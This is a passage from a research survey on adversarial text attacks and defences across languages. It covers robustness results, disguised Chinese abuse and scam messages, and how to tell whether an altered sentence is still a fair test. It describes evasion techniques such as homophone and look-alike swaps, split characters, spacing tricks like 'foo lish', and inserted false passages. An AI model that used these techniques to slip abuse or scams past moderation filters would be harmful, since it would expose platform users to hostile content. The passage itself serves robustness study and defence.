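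**Korean** writes each syllable as a block of letters. A program can list the letters in every block, so it could generate many of the links automatically. People already swap blocks that look alike, writing 댕댕이 for 멍멍이 ("doggy") because 댕 looks like 멍. Pronunciation mostly follows spelling, so a tool like Polyphone BERT is less necessary. But Korean attaches particles and endings to words, so a method like C²TU would need to find listed words inside longer ones.

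For Arabic, restoring misspelled words looks more promising than giving similar letters similar vectors. A graph of similar letters would be easy to build, because Arabic has few letters and Alshemali and Kalita's 13 groups of confusable letters already provide most of it. But a single Arabic letter has no meaning of its own, so similar vectors for two letters would give a classifier little information about the intended word. To restore a misspelled word, a language model like C²TU's could choose among the dictionary words that resemble it. The dictionary would need to cover inflected forms and attached clitics.

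The pictures would also have to show the shapes Arabic letters take at different positions in a word. The letters ن (*n*) and ي (*y*) look alike in the middle of a word but not at the end, so an image network given only isolated letters would miss the similarity.

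## Can one multilingual defence, or one large model, cover every language?

Arabic diacritic strippers and Chinese similarity graphs each suit one writing system, and most languages have no comparable tools. A multilingual model might make such tools unnecessary. XLM-R processes about 100 languages with one set of weights, so a defence trained into it on English text might also work in Turkish or Bangla. Alternatively, the largest language models may already handle altered text well enough to need no defence.

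### Why a defence might carry over

A multilingual model tends to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, though the match is imperfect. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) treats the mismatch as a kind of perturbation. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that the model produces for a text $x$ with label $y$, and let $g$ be the part that turns the vector into a label. Training then aims for

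$$g(h(x) + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

so that the label survives any shift of the vector up to a size $\varepsilon$. If the French translation of an English review lies within that distance, a classifier that has seen only English reviews should get the French one right too. Robust training of this kind, through adversarial training or random smoothing, did improve classification in languages for which the classifier had no training examples.

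The same reasoning suggests that the classifier would resist altered wording in any language, as long as the change moves the vector by less than $\varepsilon$. But a change that looks small on the page can move the vector far. In Alajmi and colleagues' experiment, adding vowel marks cut multilingual BERT's accuracy on Arabic tweets from 87% to 45%. English has no such marks, so training on altered English text doesn't expose a model to them.

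*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that multilingual models process different scripts in separate internal subspaces. When the researchers rewrote text in Latin letters, the models' internal activity matched neither the original script nor English. This separation remained even in larger models, which could translate the rewritten text well. A defence that adjusts how a model handles Latin letters might therefore leave its handling of Arabic or Bangla letters largely unchanged. This is an inference, since the paper tested no defences.

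Sharing a model or defence across languages can help those with little text of their own, because they benefit from text in the others. In Lent's tests, XLM-R large withstood TextFooler better than small single-language models, although it is also much larger.

### English practice or practice in every language?

The clearest test of a shared defence is in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil, 2021), which studies question answering. It uses parallel questions and passages in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. The attack adds a false sentence to the passage. In one example, the question asks for a programming language used to write macros, and the added sentence gives the name of a record company as the answer.

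The researchers then trained multilingual BERT on passages with false sentences, once in English only and once in all seven languages, using machine translations for the other six. The table gives F1 scores averaged over all pairings of question and passage languages. The false sentence is in the language of the passage and gives a random answer to a slightly changed version of the question.

| Training data | Ordinary passages | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Ordinary passages, with defence |
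|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 52.1 | 36.3 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| All seven languages | 58.3 | 36.6 | 57.1 | 57.9 |

English-only training recovered about half of the score lost to the attack, and training in all seven languages recovered about 94%. These averages include pairings with English, so they probably overstate the benefit of English-only training a little. English-only training worked better when the false sentence was in English, raising the score from 27.7 to 46.9. Training in all seven languages barely reduced performance on ordinary passages.

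One program could produce training data for seven languages because a false sentence stays false when translated. Homophone swaps and missing dots can't be translated, so somebody who knows the script has to work out how to generate them. Even the translated data was uneven across languages. The researchers had to find each answer again in the translated passage, and they succeeded for only 24% of the Hindi examples, compared with at least 90% for the other languages.

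The shared multilingual BERT was also more vulnerable than an English BERT to the attack on English passages. Its score fell from 89.0 to 38.3, while the English model's fell from 86.0 to 47.8.

Studies of spelling noise suggest that defences transfer only partly between languages, at best. *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023) trained models on one language with random letter changes and tested them on dialects and related languages. The noise helped in one of three settings, and the result depended on the task and on how much vocabulary the two languages shared. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) found that existing multilingual models did poorly on errors taken from a record of people's edits. An extra stage of pretraining made them more robust, but the kinds of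 error varied enough between languages that the paper calls for separate study of each.

*AnchorRep* (2026) found that a defence built from English prompts also worked against harmful requests in Spanish and Chinese, but those requests were unaltered translations. No study yet seems to have trained a classifier on altered text in one language and then attacked it in another.

### Does a Bangla classifier need a Bangla model?

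*destroR* bears on the choice between a model built for one language and one that covers many. It trained five models to label the sentiment of Bangla texts, gave each adversarial training, and then attacked them again. The table shows how often two of the attacks still succeeded. One of these, BAE, hides words and has a BERT model suggest replacements.

| Model | Languages in pretraining | TextFooler | BAE |
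|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | Many Indian languages | 20.6% | 40.2% |
| XLM-R | About 100 | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| IndicBERTv2 | Many Indian languages | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| BanglaBERT | Bangla | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | Bangla mixed with English | 39.6% | 64.2% |

The two models made for Bangla were the easiest to fool. *destroR* attributes MuRIL's lead to its broader subword vocabulary but didn't test that explanation. Covering more languages can't be the whole reason, because IndicBERTv2 also covers many languages but did hardly better than BanglaBERT under BAE.

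Nobody checked by hand whether the altered Bangla texts kept their meaning, so the absolute rates may include many rewordings that did not. The ranking of the models is more believable, since every model was tested against the same two attacks and MuRIL came first against both.

The effect of the adversarial training is harder to judge, because *destroR* gives no matching results for the models without it. The classifiers were still poorly protected against BAE, which succeeded 51.7% of the time after training on all the kinds of attack together and 56.2% after training on paraphrases alone. Oddly, paraphrase attacks succeeded slightly more often after training on paraphrases (16.4%) than after training on texts translated into English and back (15.4%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

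### Rewriting the text first

A defender can leave the classifier alone and put a second model in front of it to undo the attacker's changes. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained T5, a text generator, for this job. TextFooler's successive swaps produce a chain of versions $\hat{x}_1, \hat{x}_2, \ldots, \hat{x}_k$ on the way to the one that fools the classifier. The rewriter $T$ learns to get back to the original from any point in the chain, and to leave ordinary text alone:

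$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, k, \qquad T(x) = x.$$

On film reviews, the rewriter beat the best earlier defence by more than four points in resisting attacks, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the earlier defence. After training only on film reviews, it also improved resistance on news articles by more than 10 points. All four datasets were in English.

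Large language models can attempt the same thing without special training. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to restore the text. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) does this for English sentiment and inference tasks. It instructs the model to preserve the meaning, leave natural text unchanged, and modify attacked text so that it receives the correct label. The last instruction is awkward because the model must first work out the correct label, and if it can do that reliably, there is little need for a separate classifier.

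Chinese also has rewriters, TextShield's translator and C²TU, but both are built around the sounds and shapes of Chinese characters. Korean shows what can happen when a corrector doesn't fit the errors. A typing error can change the letters within a Korean syllable block. For example, dropping the last letter of the first block in 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold") gives 가기 (*gagi*, "going"). Other errors leave a stray letter outside any block.

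Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put jamo-level typos into 35,030 exam questions, affecting 5% to 25% of the syllables. They then tried three remedies on four language models.

The first was KoGEC, a small translation model adapted to correct Korean grammar. When typos came from hitting a neighbouring key, correcting the question with KoGEC first lowered the accuracy of all four models by 0.5 to 1.2 points. KoGEC repaired some stray letters but often left a wrong syllable unchanged if it was a possible Korean syllable. In a badly damaged question about "accounting information", it dropped "accounting". A current large model might well rewrite the questions better.

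Warning the models that the question might contain typing errors changed accuracy by about a point in either direction.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the models' accuracy on exam questions but did not make them less sensitive to typing errors. Reasoning raised the accuracy of A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, from 49.5% to 57.1% on clean questions and from 46.2% to 52.5% on questions with neighbouring-key slips. The slips therefore lowered its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with reasoning, compared with 3.3 without. In two of the other three models, the slips also lowered accuracy more with reasoning than without it.

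### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, made the broadest test of ordinary mistakes. Their program, MulTypo, imitates a typist on the standard keyboard of each language:

1. It picks words at random, favouring longer ones, and skips numbers so that a maths problem keeps its answer.
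2. It picks a position in the word, usually towards the middle or end.
3. It drops a letter, adds one, replaces one with a neighbouring key, or swaps two adjacent letters that different hands would type.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the altered sentences looked natural. English readers accepted 10 of 15 sentences on average when the program took the keyboard into account, and about five when it did not. Arabic readers accepted 6.0 with the keyboard and 6.6 without it, so the Arabic results are weaker evidence about real typing.

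Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and found that the harm from typing errors depended heavily on the task. When 10% of the words had errors, Qwen's score for judging how one sentence relates to another hardly changed, but its reading comprehension score fell from over 50 to about 45. Its score on school maths problems fell from about 40 to 27 when 70% of the words had errors. A classifier can often miss a word and still choose the right label, whereas a model that misreads one quantity or relation in a maths problem will probably get the whole answer wrong.

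The table shows how much each family's average score changed, relative to clean text, with errors in 10% of the words.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali (Bangla) | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |
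| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of data and use the Latin alphabet. The table supports this only loosely. Greek has its own alphabet and did about as well as German, while Russian, which has plenty of data, had the worst results in two model families but some of the best in Qwen. The languages also don't all appear in the same datasets, and Gemma's gain in English suggests that differences of a couple of points may mean nothing. Hindi is the most consistent case, with a loss of more than 8% in every family.

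Results on competition maths were similar. As errors accumulated, scores fell more in Russian and especially Bengali than in English, French and German, though each language had only 60 problems, so one problem changes a score by 1.7 points.

In two of the three families, the largest model lost less than the smallest. The loss fell from 9.9% of the score to 3.7% for Gemma, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. Qwen's smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. The largest model in the test has only 13 billion parameters, so we can't infer much from these results about today's leading systems. Among Lee and Lee's Korean models, the larger version of EXAONE lost more than the smaller one when letters changed places.

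*MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in maths problems instead of the spelling, also found no clear link between size and robustness, but it found that Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Better training may matter more than extra parameters. Performance still fell more in languages with little data than in the others.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but didn't make models more resistant to errors. When 40% of the words had errors, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on school maths, at least as large a drop as the untuned models had. Putting more worked examples in the prompt didn't narrow the gap between scores on clean text and text with errors.

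MulTypo leaves out Turkish, and it can't handle Chinese, where a typist can slip in typing the pinyin or in choosing the character. Japanese typing also involves a conversion step, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) treats Japanese as needing a separate test from English and Chinese.

### Disguised Chinese and the leading models

*SinoGlyphBench* tests the large models on wording deliberately disguised to get past a filter, rather than on accidental typing errors. It takes 980 Chinese posts from three earlier collections, including CNTP and PCR-ToxiCN, and labels each one as hostile to a social group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge.

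Annotators marked the words that decide the label, such as an insult or the group it targets. The researchers then disguised only those words, only the rest of the post, or both, using either split characters or foreign look-alikes. The same model judges each post with and without the disguise, using the same prompt, so a drop in accuracy can't come from one set of posts being harder than the other.

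Across 176,916 such pairs, the 12 models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. They lost 18% of those decisions when the deciding words were left undisguised, 23% when only those words were disguised, and 32% when everything was. Overall, the share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7. With everything disguised, the share of harmful posts missed rose by 12.5 points.

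Although 24.3% of the correct decisions became wrong, overall accuracy fell by only five points, from about 50% to 45%. Those losses alone would have lowered accuracy by about 12 points (24.3% of 50), so wrong decisions that became correct must have raised it by about 7. Many of the changed answers were probably borderline cases that any rewording could have changed. A control set of harmless rewordings would show how many.

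The models' accuracy was low even on the original posts. They got 89% of the harmless ones right but only 30% of the abusive ones and 6% of the unclear ones. The human annotators also disagreed a lot, with agreement of 0.33 before they settled their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rises in missed harm and false alarms are easier to interpret, because they don't depend on telling hostile posts from abusive ones.

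Results varied greatly between the models behind this average. The next table shows the share of correct decisions that eight of them kept when the whole post was disguised. The figures come from a stricter set of 157 posts. Each model had classified about 90 to 110 of these correctly before they were disguised, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Model | Split characters | Foreign look-alikes | Look-alikes, with a warning |
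|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% |

Splitting characters barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, kept only half of its correct decisions, while Intern-S2 Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model from the same developer, kept 82%. Size alone does not explain why some models in the table did better than others.

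The warning in the last column told the model that the text might be disguised, listed the usual tricks, and added that disguise is not itself an offence. Across all the models and conditions, the warning raised the share of correct decisions the models kept by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. It helped GPT-5.5 a great deal with posts full of look-alike characters. But when only the deciding words had split characters, the share of correct decisions GPT-5.5 kept fell from 93.8% without the warning to 82.9% with it.

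With the ordinary prompt, showing the models a picture of the text instead of plain text raised the share of decisions they kept on foreign look-alikes from 76.2% to 80.7%, presumably because カロ looks like 加 in a picture. On split characters, the share fell from 83.6% to 78.1%. The picture averages leave out the two DeepSeek models, which accept only text.

Each model also had to write out the author's intended message. In about a third of the disguised cases, the model recovered the message more or less correctly but still chose the wrong label. Models often mislabelled the undisguised posts too, so most of those errors may have little to do with the disguise. A filter would therefore still make mistakes even if every disguised post were first rewritten perfectly.

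### Results on newer models

In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on a different task. They wrote 600 artificial messages like those that lure people to gambling or scam sites, and disguised each one in six ways with homophones, look-alikes, split characters and stray symbols. The models had to restore each message and name the web address it pointed to.

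| Model | Correct address | Whole message restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2% | 16.1% |

The share of correct addresses rose quickly between versions, by 22 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and by 49 from Kimi K2.6 to K3. The second column is strict, since one wrong character or a wrong guess at the message's purpose counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's restorations had a character error rate of only 1.1%.

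Qwen3.6-Plus did badly here but was among the better models on *SinoGlyphBench*. The tasks differ, because a web address must be exactly right, while a moderator can miss a few characters and still see that a post is abusive. Even so, a model's good result on one kind of disguise does not reliably predict how well it will handle another.

These models also did not have to detect disguised text, as a moderator must, because their task was to restore it. GPT-4o was good at pinyin but still missed more than half of the offensive comments in Guo and colleagues' collection. The newest models may have closed that gap, but neither benchmark measures whether they have.

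### What scale has fixed

Undoing a known kind of Chinese disguise on request is close to solved for the best models. Ordinary typing errors do little harm to simple classification in English, French or German, even with fairly small models. A team that can afford to send every text to a leading model probably gains little from an English synonym defence or a Chinese spelling corrector.

The results are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because neither MulTypo nor *SinoGlyphBench* searches for the change that hurts a particular model most. MulTypo places its errors at random, and *SinoGlyphBench* applies a fixed list of replacements. In Tan and colleagues' attack on English inflections, searching for harmful forms did more than three times as much damage as choosing forms at random. A patient spammer could therefore do more damage than the figures for the large models show.

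These studies also provide little evidence about Turkish or Arabic. MulTypo doesn't include Turkish, its Arabic errors were not realistic, and the models it tests are small. The two benchmarks that test leading models are about Chinese, which has far more training text than most languages.

To keep costs down, a platform that checks every post will often want a small, fast classifier, but attacks in Bangla, Arabic and Chinese have worked best against small classifiers. For these, the evidence favours combining a shared model with simple preprocessing for each script, such as removing Arabic vowel marks. Rosenthal and colleagues' results suggest sharing one model across languages and training it on altered text in every language it has to serve, rather than relying on English training to carry over.

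The large model can then handle the doubtful cases. Lee and Lee built a version of this for Korean. A simple detector uses the language model's internal activity to trigger step-by-step reasoning only when a question seems to contain typing errors. On questions with swapped letters, this raised A.X-3.1-Light's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.0%, almost as much as reasoning about every question (52.1%). Across the four models, it cut the length of the output by about 37%.

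The detector also recognised a kind of slip absent from its training data. Given one altered and one clean question, it rated the altered one as more suspicious about 90% to 94% of the time. Lee and Lee tested it only on Korean, so it may not detect Arabic vowel marks or Chinese homophones. The detector would also give attackers a new target, since disguised text that it misses never reaches the stronger model.

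## How can one tell whether an altered sentence is still a fair test?

An altered text tests robustness only if a competent reader would give it the same label as the original. An attack success rate assumes this, because it counts every change in the classifier's answer as a mistake. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, warned early on that an attack must not change a text's correct output, and noted that few attacks took this into account.

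Researchers can check four things about an altered text:

- whether a reader who sees only the altered text would choose the original label
- whether it means the same as the original
- whether the change introduced grammatical errors
- whether a reader would believe that a person wrote it.

A text can pass some of these checks and fail others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from Shakespearean English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical but clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but doesn't sound like Shakespeare.

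### Attacks that changed the right answer

Alshahrani and colleagues print several of their successful Arabic attacks. One altered a post in Levantine dialect that reads "May God have mercy on Nadine" and adds "I know how difficult it is". Arabic speakers use the first phrase for someone who has died, and the post is labelled negative. The attack replaced *yarḥam* ("have mercy on") with *yaḥmī* ("protect"), which people say of the living. The classifier's output changed to positive, and the researchers counted this as a success.

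The new sentence is grammatical and natural, but it now implies that Nadine is alive. Because it mentions difficulty, the right label is somewhat uncertain, but "positive" is no longer clearly wrong. AraBERT generated the new verb because it fits the gap in "May God ... Nadine".

The hotel reviews have four grades: Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. In one review, the attack changed "good" to "excellent", and the classifier correctly raised the grade from Good to Excellent. In another, the attack changed "exceptional" to "excellent", and the classifier lowered the grade from Excellent to Good. This case is less clear, because "excellent" is slightly weaker praise but the guest still wrote that everything was beautiful. With only two labels, positive and negative, neither swap would have mattered. When the labels depend on the degree of praise, a replacement has to match the original word in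 strength as well as in meaning.

Four native speakers rated a sample of the altered hotel reviews, and the average score for similarity of meaning was about 88%. This doesn't mean that 88% of the reviews kept their meaning. Alshahrani and colleagues divided the average rating by the maximum of 5, so 88% is an average of 4.4. If 85% of the ratings were 5 and the other 15% were 1, the average would be

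$$0.85 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 1 = 4.4,$$

so the score could hide a large minority of reviews whose meaning had changed completely. The raters also judged similarity, not the grade each review deserved, and they saw no dialect posts like the one about Nadine.

### How many replacements are really synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that the PWWS attack had replaced in English news items. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, without checking which sense the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "praise", and its synonym is "commend". PWWS could instead choose "urge", a synonym for another sense, and produce "I highly urge it".

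Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% belonged to a different sense. The 75% figure may be too high, because an automatic tool chose the sense of each original word and WordNet often separates senses that are very close.

Other sources of candidates contained even fewer synonyms. On average, a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses included 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 in a wrong sense and 1.6 forms of the same word. WordNet listed none of these relations for the other 27.

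The usual filters miss many of these bad candidates. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the sentence encoder's similarity score fell about as much as it did with true synonyms. Swapping ten words for random common ones still left the score at roughly 0.8, and many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. The grammar checker LanguageTool found an average of one error in texts where the researchers had put more than four verbs into the wrong form.

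Raising the threshold on word similarity doesn't solve the problem, because other forms of a word tend to score higher than its synonyms. A strict threshold would keep "recommends" and discard "commend". Chiang and Lee studied only English, but the problem would probably be worse in Turkish, where a noun has dozens of forms.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. But a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. To test whether labels survive, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge short English reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. The readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9%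 of the altered ones. They correctly labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler but only 55.4% of those altered by BAE, which is close to guessing.

Readers also mislabelled some originals, so the share of unfair tests isn't simply the 28% of altered reviews that they labelled differently. Let $a_0$ be the readers' accuracy on originals, $a_1$ their accuracy on altered reviews, and $q$ the share of alterations that reversed the sentiment. If readers judge the reversed reviews as accurately as any others, then

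$$a_1 = (1-q)\,a_0 + q\,(1-a_0), \qquad q = \frac{a_0-a_1}{2a_0-1} \approx 22\%.$$

If the bad alterations instead made reviews so unclear that readers had to guess, the same reasoning gives about 44%. Either way, a substantial share of the "successful" attacks were not fair tests.

### Why does one threshold not suit every language?

Sentence encoders are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. In a language that an encoder handles poorly, a harmless change might move a sentence's vector a long way, so a similarity threshold of 0.80 would reject good alterations. The encoder might also give most sentences in that language similar vectors, so the same threshold would accept almost anything. Alshahrani and colleagues took their threshold of 0.80 from English work, and the sentence about Nadine passed it. Lent used one word-similarity threshold, 0.6, for all 70 languages.

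Alajmi and colleagues report two similarity scores for each of their Arabic attacks. The first is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the original and altered texts. The second converts the angle into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos\theta)}{\pi}.$$

For the conjunction swaps, the cosine was 93% to 96%, which suggests nearly identical texts. The second score was 50% to 52%, and under this formula 50% means a right angle, or no similarity. A cosine of 0.96 should give a second score of about 0.91, so the two scores can't come from the same vectors.

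The scores rank the attacks differently. The paraphrases scored far lower than the conjunction swaps on cosine similarity (39%) but well above them on a second score (61%). Alajmi and colleagues concluded from these scores that their altered texts were grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals, but they report no check by human readers.

An encoder-based similarity check can be too strict for disguised Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* shows a post with some characters split into parts. Readers can still follow it, but an encoder scored its similarity to the original at only 0.67. A heavier disguise that made a phrase hard to identify scored 0.54. A threshold of 0.80 would reject both, although people recovered nearly all the individual characters in the benchmark's tests.

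Edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, has similar problems. Writing كتب (*kataba*, "he wrote") with its vowel marks, as كَتَبَ, adds three characters to a three-letter word without changing its meaning, while changing بيت ("house") to بنت ("girl") replaces only one. By this measure, Alajmi and colleagues' diacritics attack altered 10% to 33% of the text, although every letter stayed the same.

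A percentage limit on changed characters is also stricter for shorter sentences. One changed character is 10% of a ten-character Chinese sentence but less than 2% of an English sentence with sixty letters, so a 5% limit would rule out any change to the Chinese sentence and allow three in the English one.

Counting words instead of characters doesn't make the limits equal across languages. A limit of 10% allows two changes in a sentence of twenty English words but only one in a sentence of twelve Turkish words. The one Turkish change may alter more of the meaning, since a single word such as *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". In a nine-word Turkish sentence, the attack couldn't change anything, so the classifier would appear perfectly robust.

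### Setting the threshold from human judgements

Researchers can make thresholds comparable by choosing them so that readers accept the same share of altered texts in each language:

1. Run the attack at several thresholds, from loose to strict.
2. At each threshold, ask speakers of the language to judge a random sample of the altered texts that fooled the classifier.
3. Choose the loosest threshold at which readers accept at least a fixed share, such as 90%.

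If $A_\ell(\tau)$ is the share of texts that readers accept in language $\ell$ at threshold $\tau$, the chosen threshold is

$$\tau_\ell = \min\{\tau : A_\ell(\tau) \ge 0.9\}.$$

This might give 0.85 for English and 0.95 for Arabic, but about nine in ten successes would be fair tests in both languages.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used a similar procedure for English. Ten people rated each of 100 altered texts at five thresholds, and on average they agreed the meaning was the same once sentence similarity reached 0.98. A separate survey of word pairs led to a threshold of 0.9 for word similarity. With both thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate on single-sentence film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing the word threshold raised it to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

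Other studies shouldn't copy the 0.98, because it applies to one encoder. An average rating can hide a minority of bad texts, as in the Arabic hotel reviews, so a fixed acceptance rate is safer than an average.

The sample must be large enough to measure that rate. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points for a sample of 200 texts and more than nine for a sample of ten. Lent's ten rated pairs per language are therefore too few to set a separate threshold for each.

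The same method can set the limit on the number of changes. Researchers would start from translations of the same sentences, allow one changed word, then two, and stop before the acceptance rate falls below 90%. They could treat Arabic diacritics separately, so that adding a mark counts toward the limit only if readers say it changed the word.

Calibrating the threshold doesn't help if the score can't separate good alterations from bad ones. If an encoder rates opposites as highly as synonyms, there may be no threshold at which readers accept 90% of the alterations. With a poor encoder, a threshold strict enough to reach 90% may also reject most of the good rewordings. The attack would then rarely succeed, and the classifier would look safer than it is. A study should therefore report how many acceptable rewordings its threshold rejects. It should also recheck the threshold for each new classifier,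 because the share of bad replacements among successful attacks can change.

### Who should judge the texts?

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked labels by mixing altered reviews with unrelated originals, so that no reader compared two versions of the same review while labelling. Readers do need to see both versions to judge whether the meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people tend to say yes when most of the words match. Readers in that study instead rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 out of 5, where 3 meant "not sure".

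Raters should also judge some unaltered texts. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews, but also 21% of the originals. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), raters scored some pairs of identical texts, which shows the highest score one can realistically expect. If identical texts averaged 4.5, for example, a rating of 4.4 for altered texts would be excellent.

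For Arabic, the raters should speak the dialect of the text. A Moroccan reader may not know whether a phrase sounds natural in the Gulf, and could mistake an ordinary dialect spelling for an error. Alshahrani and colleagues had people rate only the hotel reviews because these are mostly in standard Arabic, whose grammar is easier to judge. The dialect posts were left unrated, although AraBERT's average score fell much further on them.

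Two of the four raters had degrees in Arabic. For the texts that fooled the convolutional network, these linguists gave a grammar score of 92%, and the other raters gave 99%. For the texts that fooled AraBERT, the linguists gave the higher score for meaning, 91% compared with 86%. With only two people in each group, these gaps may reflect individual habits. Still, it makes sense to ask linguists about grammar and ordinary readers about labels and plausibility, since spam and reviews are seen by ordinary readers.

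Where native speakers are hard to find, fluent second-language speakers may help label altered sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that English proficiency didn't affect how well people labelled altered reviews, although more proficient readers reported more new grammatical errors. Software is a poor substitute for either group. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

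### What does disagreement between raters mean?

Each text needs at least two raters, so that researchers can measure how far they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each rater accepts 90% of the texts and they agree on 88%. Chance alone would give $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is only 0.33. Out of every 100 texts, at least one rater rejected 16, but both rejected only four. The raters mostly agree that the texts are good, but they can't reliably identify the bad ones.

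Low agreement among annotators may mean that the instructions were unclear, which researchers can fix, or that the texts have no single right label. The annotators for *SinoGlyphBench*, for example, often disagreed at first. They settled on one label per post through discussion, but the borderline posts were still ambiguous. If people disagree about the original post, a model that changes its answer when the post is disguised hasn't clearly made a mistake.

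One solution is to calculate attack success rates only on original texts that several raters labelled the same way, and to report how many texts this removes. The remaining texts will be easier to classify than texts in real use, so the results won't show how a classifier handles borderline cases. Lent had one rater per language, so couldn't measure agreement between raters, and Alshahrani and colleagues don't report agreement.

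### Does a real attacker need good grammar?

Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter doesn't care whether the sentence is elegant. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should reflect this. Their top priorities are keeping the harmful meaning and fooling the filter in few attempts. They consider it less important to keep the changes small and the wording fluent.

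Their own attack, ROCKET, uses simple changes such as writing "foo lish" for "foolish" or adding harmless words at the end. Against a classifier of hateful English tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per tweet, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. Against a spam classifier, however, ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% of emails.

The argument is convincing when the attacker's readers will put up with odd text. People who want to find an illegal gambling site will read past a misspelling, and an insult still hurts with a space in it. It is weaker for phishing emails and fake reviews, which work only if the reader trusts them. Chen and colleagues note that spam and fake news get a better response when they look natural. Many of these experiments also use sentiment analysis, which Chen and colleagues point out isn't a security task; nobody gains anything by making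 a classifier misread a message of condolence, for example.

| What the classifier does | Label and relevant meaning | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
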